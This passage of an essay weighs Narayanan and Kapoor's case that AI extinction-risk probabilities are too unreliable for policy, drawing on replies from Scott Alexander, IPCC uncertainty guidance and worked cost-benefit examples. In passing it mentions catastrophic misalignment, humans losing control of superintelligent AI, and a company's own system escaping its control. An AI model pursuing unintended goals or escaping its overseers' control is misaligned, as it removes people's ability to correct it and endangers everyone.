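4. Theory cannot provide it, because nobody has a reliable model of how AI would cause extinction.
5. That leaves forecasters' personal judgement, but their estimates differ by orders of magnitude and no track record shows whom to trust.
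6. Governments should therefore not restrict AI on the basis of these estimates.

The third step concerns the reference class, a set of past events similar to the one forecasters want to predict. Car insurers use accidents involving similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Geopolitical forecasters have a harder choice. In 2015 they could have compared a Greek exit from the euro to failed negotiations, countries leaving international agreements or forced currency conversions. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

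Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this is a difference of degree, and that even insurers have no uniquely correct reference class. But if similarity is a matter of degree, a poor reference class could support a wide range rather than no estimate. A reader who commented on the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, recommended starting from the closest reference classes available, adjusting for the differences and allowing wider margins of error.

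To illustrate the fourth step, Narayanan and Kapoor use a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching a known set of plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and he treats the rest of the man's behaviour as predictable. Asteroid forecasters are in a similar position because they can rely on physics. AI forecasters have tried to estimate the computing power needed for human-level AI by assuming that it is about as much as a brain uses. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this approach far shakier than the asteroid models, and it doesn't address whether people would lose control of the AI.

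Estimates from physical models can also depend on guesses, because any model may be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Nick Bostrom's remark that this possibility often dominates the assessment of unlikely catastrophes. Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the model is badly wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall probability is then about 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, ten thousand times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from guesses about how likely the model is to be badly wrong and how high the risk would be if it were. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters who allow for such errors are bound to be guessing. For very small risks, this is true even of forecasters with a good model.

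In support of the fifth step, Narayanan and Kapoor cite reasons that forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament. One was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and accidentally kill everyone. Another was that AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anybody else's. Their claim that track records cannot help relies partly on the calculation about small risks, which overstated the difficulty. Even so, skill at predicting other events might not carry over to predicting extinction.

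The argument depends more on its first two steps than on the spread. If every forecaster said 5% and none could explain why, a company that had to stop releasing its models could still reasonably ask for a justification. The spread matters mainly as evidence that reasonable people can reject any particular number.

### How much the argument rules out

Narayanan and Kapoor defend only the conclusion about policy. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they think forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. They say they largely agree with people who defend probabilities for unique events, and that the estimates could in theory become reliable enough to use. They also support forecasts of AI milestones, such as performance on tests or effects on jobs, because forecasters can build a track record on those.

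Although they call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and propose to "cut the charade of quantification", they explicitly don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. They ask forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and praise the 2022 tournament for doing so. But they want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply report researchers' average answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence against publishing bare numbers is how people react to them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view of AI as techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve the label for an estimate about a thousand times lower. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* describes a television interview in September 2026 in which Geoffrey Hinton said an estimate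 above 10% was not unreasonable. The presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." The article's complaint is that hardly anyone asked where such estimates came from. These reactions are a reason to publish the reasoning along with the number, but not to replace the number with words, because people could react to "a serious chance of extinction" in the same way.

### Defences of probabilities for unique events

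Scott Alexander defended such probabilities before Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he imagines an expert who reports that a Mars landing by 2050 is "very unlikely". Trips to Pluto and the Andromeda galaxy by 2050 are also very unlikely, but the expert would not want to treat all three alike. She could invent more phrases and hope everyone understands them the same way, or she could give a number such as 5%.

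Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to convey how much a person knows. Someone can give 50% for a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an event she knows nothing about. People already use the word "no" this way. It is the right answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?", which many studies have tested, and to "Does drinking monkey blood cause autism?", which nobody has studied. A listener who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask.

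Alexander's defence of stating numbers is good, but Joyce and Kaplan would reject part of it. Alexander says that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should have a credence of 50%. This applies the principle of indifference, which would give extinction a probability of one-third if the possibilities were divided into extinction, permanent disempowerment and neither. Alexander's more important point is that nobody is in this position. People know that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. This knowledge could rule out some probabilities without singling one out.

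Forecasters also prefer numbers because they reveal inconsistencies. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a country's power grid, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand. Her current estimate must then be at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the figure she gave. If she had called the risk "negligible" and said an attack would make her "more concerned", nobody could have noticed the problem. Ranges would also have revealed it, if they were narrow enough.

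None of this refutes Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy. A probability estimate can be clear, consistent and useful to the person who holds it without giving a government enough reason to restrict other people.

### Speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that treats AI as a tool comparable to earlier transformative technologies. The essay classes catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, as a "speculative risk". This means the true risk may be zero, and research could show whether it is.

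Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the risk of an asteroid strike with the risk of nuclear war. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They were uncertain because their measurements were imprecise, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% risk of nuclear war in the next decade is uncertain mostly because nobody can know how events will unfold. More observations probably wouldn't settle that question.

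In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his colleagues reject the distinction between nuclear war and AI catastrophe. They argue that someone who knew the whole future would give each a probability of either 0% or 100%. Forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. Alexander and his colleagues accept that AI is the harder case, but they think the difference is only one of degree.

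Even if the distinction is sound, it doesn't justify ignoring speculative risks. Suppose a precaution costs $2 and prevents a loss of $100, and a person thinks the probability of the loss is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. Her credence in the loss is 5%, so she should take the precaution, just as she should if 5% were a settled probability. Because the risk is speculative, she also has a reason to pay for research, and to wait for the results if waiting is safe.

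Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to fund research on AI risks, monitor how people use AI, and count the evidence a policy would produce as one of its benefits. The remaining disagreement is about what to do before the results arrive. Alexander and his colleagues compare AI with COVID-19 in early March 2020, when some people extrapolated from the spread of the virus in Wuhan and others thought that predicting a pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. They warn against treating great uncertainty about a danger as proof that there is none.

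One successful warning doesn't show how often such warnings are right, and Alexander and his colleagues mention a false alarm, the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. But their point doesn't depend on the success rate, because someone who doubted that a pandemic was coming could still have thought it likely enough to justify buying masks.

### Policies that help whatever the risk

The 2025 essay also gives reasons to distrust cost-benefit analysis that don't depend on the probability of extinction. Nobody knows how much good a restriction on AI would prevent, or even whether it would make a catastrophe more or less likely. People also disagree about how bad extinction would be, since some count the people who would never be born. And it is unclear how to measure the harm of a government exceeding its legitimate authority.

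Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their main assumptions are wrong. They favour resilience, or preparing society to limit damage when something goes wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, requirements to report harmful incidents and more technical expertise in government. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring a licence to build it or banning the release of models that anyone can download and modify.

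In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *AI as Normal Technology* that an intervention is more extraordinary if it responds to anticipated instead of demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. The more of these features it has, the stronger the case for it must be. They regard voluntary safety tests before a model's release as fairly mild, and US export controls on computer chips as modest.

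More recently, in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that expected-value calculations can reveal how badly governments have prepared for pandemics. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such calculations for biological risks, but they still reject them for existential risk from AI. In *At a glance*, they still list the 2024 essay among their foundational work.

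Other sceptics dislike the numbers but support some action. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* dismisses talk of AI acting on its own motives but accepts that AI poses real risks that governments need to address. It recommends examining the particular ways a catastrophe could happen, which policymakers can do without agreeing on a probability for any of them.

### Whether unreliability cuts both ways

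The 2024 essay claims that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Commenters at AI as Normal Technology objected that this is also a judgement about likelihood. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it.

The 2025 essay gives three reasons for the claim. If many applications rely on a few models, a flaw in one affects everybody. If a country relies on keeping AI in few hands, it will be badly prepared when somebody steals a model. And if only a few companies can build advanced AI, only their employees can study it closely. These reasons are sensible, but they aren't a reference class or a precise model, and reasonable people reject them. Narayanan and Kapoor could plausibly reply that a qualitative judgement is good enough to guide policy, but supporters of restrictions could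 then rely on qualitative judgements too.

The same difficulty affects some of the policies they support. They say that releasing open models and promoting competition will help if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Recommending policies with that risk, even cautiously, seems to require judging that uncontrollable superintelligence is fairly unlikely, at least for now.

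Some readers also asked why policies should have to help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. Requiring a measure to help whatever the risk amounts to using the lower end of someone's range as the estimate. A measure that reduces a risk does more good the higher the risk is, so if it is worth its cost at the lowest probability in that range, it is worth it at all the others. If "negligible" means practically zero, the requirement can be even stricter. With a credal interval of 0.1% to 20%, paying 0.05 to prevent a loss of 100 is worthwhile at every value, but it fails the test because it would be a waste of money if the risk were zero.

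Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. These people appeal to high estimates of risk, so they have to defend those estimates, including against the charge that forecasters are biased upwards. Low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if anyone used them to call for restrictions.

A burden of proof can be a reasonable way to settle cases where a person's range of probabilities leaves the choice open. Maximality permits either option, so a government could adopt the rule that it leaves people alone unless the evidence clearly favours interfering. It could do this without believing that the risk is low. But the rule is a weaker reason to reject a measure that is worthwhile at every probability in the range, and it hardly applies to measures that don't restrict anyone, such as paying for research.

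The justification for the burden of proof also matters. In criminal trials, one justification is that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is ten times as bad, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt, p, is greater than 10(1 − p), which means above 10/11, or about 91%. For extinction, the same reasoning gives a low threshold instead of a high one. If failing to restrict dangerous AI is a hundred times as bad as restricting safe AI, the threshold is only 1/101, or about 1%. So Narayanan and Kapoor have to base the burden on legitimacy, as the first step of their argument does, rather than on how bad each mistake is.

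But people who face a risk can also demand a justification from those who create it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", according to Prospect. Someone who agrees will think the companies have to show that their work is safe enough. Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about restricting people who aren't responsible for the harm is persuasive when criminals misuse a company's product, but less so when the danger comes from the company's own system escaping its control.

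A reader at AI as Normal Technology raised a related example, which he thought came from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose humanity received reliable but vague information that aliens would arrive in 20 years. Nobody would have a reference class or a theory for predicting what the aliens would do, yet hardly anyone would conclude that governments shouldn't prepare. The aliens' arrival is a given in this example, whereas people disagree about whether superintelligent AI will arrive. Still, the example shows that lacking a reference class and a theory doesn't by itself justify doing nothing.

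### Ways to report a poorly supported probability

A forecaster can give a probability and separately say how strong the evidence for it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, gave its authors guidance in 2010 that separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, expressed in terms that each have a numerical range. "Likely" means 66% to 100%, for example, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0% to 1%. Confidence is a judgement, from "very low" to "very high", about the evidence for a finding and how far experts agree on it.

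The guidance also covers cases where authors can't give a probability. If a process is poorly understood, they should describe the evidence and the level of agreement. If they know only the direction of a change, they should state that. With better evidence, they can give an order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability. Under the guidance, authors should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, which would presumably include existential risk from AI, and should explain why they include them.

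The likelihood terms would be too coarse for AI risk, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and a risk of one in a million. But saying only as much as the evidence supports would suit AI risk well. A panel could report a range, describe its confidence as low and list the main points on which experts disagree.

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how intelligence analysts advise governments, divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ and how much new information could change the estimate. Two analysts might both say 5%, but one might expect decisive evidence next month while the other expects none for years. An official who can wait has more reason to do so in the first case. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites their work and says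 that forecasts of AI risk do badly on the reliability of the evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. That is a reason to report low confidence alongside the probability, not to withhold it.

Officials sometimes worry that the public will not trust a source that admits uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in several experiments, including one on the BBC News website. They gave people figures on topics such as unemployment, with or without a range. Numerical ranges reduced trust in the figures and their source only slightly, while vague verbal statements of uncertainty tended to reduce it more. These results are encouraging, but the ranges described uncertainty about measured quantities, and people might react differently to a range for the probability of extinction whose upper end is 200 times its lower end.

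### A cheap measure and a costly one

A range is good enough for policy if all of it lies on the same side of the action threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people would each pay $1 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and the government scales this up in proportion, which is crude for large risks. Removing a probability p of extinction is then worth p × $1,000,000 per person.

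The cheap measure requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents and protects employees who speak out. It costs $5 per person in total and removes 1% of the risk. It is worth its cost if p × 0.01 × $1,000,000 is more than $5, so its threshold is 0.05%. The costly measure halts the development of more capable AI for many years. It costs $20,000 per person in lost benefits and removes half the risk, so its threshold is 4%.

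| Measure | Action threshold | Net benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Net benefit if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting and whistleblower protection | 0.05% | $5 | $1,995 |
| A long halt to development | 4% | −$19,500 | $80,000 |

For someone whose interval is 0.1% to 20%, that range is enough to justify the cheap measure. The range also makes the measure easier to defend in public, because the government only has to argue that the risk is above 0.05%, not defend a particular estimate. A few sceptics would still reject that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor support this kind of measure anyway, because it also helps with more ordinary problems.

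The range doesn't settle whether to halt development. Under maximality, the government may do either. Under Gamma-maximin, it has to halt, because the worst expected loss is $120,000 per person with a halt and $200,000 without one. But if the top of the range were 3% instead of 20%, the same rule would forbid the halt. So the decision would depend on whether the government took the highest estimates seriously, and people who lost $20,000 each could reasonably object to that. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing on this point.

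A single number might not help with the costly measure either. Suppose everyone agreed that the risk is 20%, but the halt could do anything from halving it to, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, increasing it by a fifth. The net benefit could then range from −$60,000 to $80,000 per person. The halt would be worth its cost only if it removed more than a tenth of the risk, so a government would learn more from studying the effects of a halt than from refining the estimate of extinction.

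A government deciding on a measure to reduce the risk from AI also needs to know what the risk would be without it, which surveys seldom ask about. Another reader at AI as Normal Technology pointed out that a forecast of an asteroid strike might be low because the forecaster expects people to deflect the asteroid, and that it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection because of that forecast. Similarly, a 1% estimate of the risk from AI is not a reason against regulation if the forecaster arrived at it by expecting governments to regulate AI. The reader doubted that anyone could define what the risk from AI would be without any such measures, because companies also make their products controllable for commercial reasons. It seems easier to define the risk without one particular measure, assuming everything else goes ahead as expected.

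Whether the halt is justified also depends on values. If the government counted future generations and treated extinction as a thousand times worse, the threshold for the halt would fall from 4% to 0.004%. The halt would then be justified at every probability from 0.1% to 20%, provided that it did halve the risk. The cheap measure is worth its cost on either valuation.
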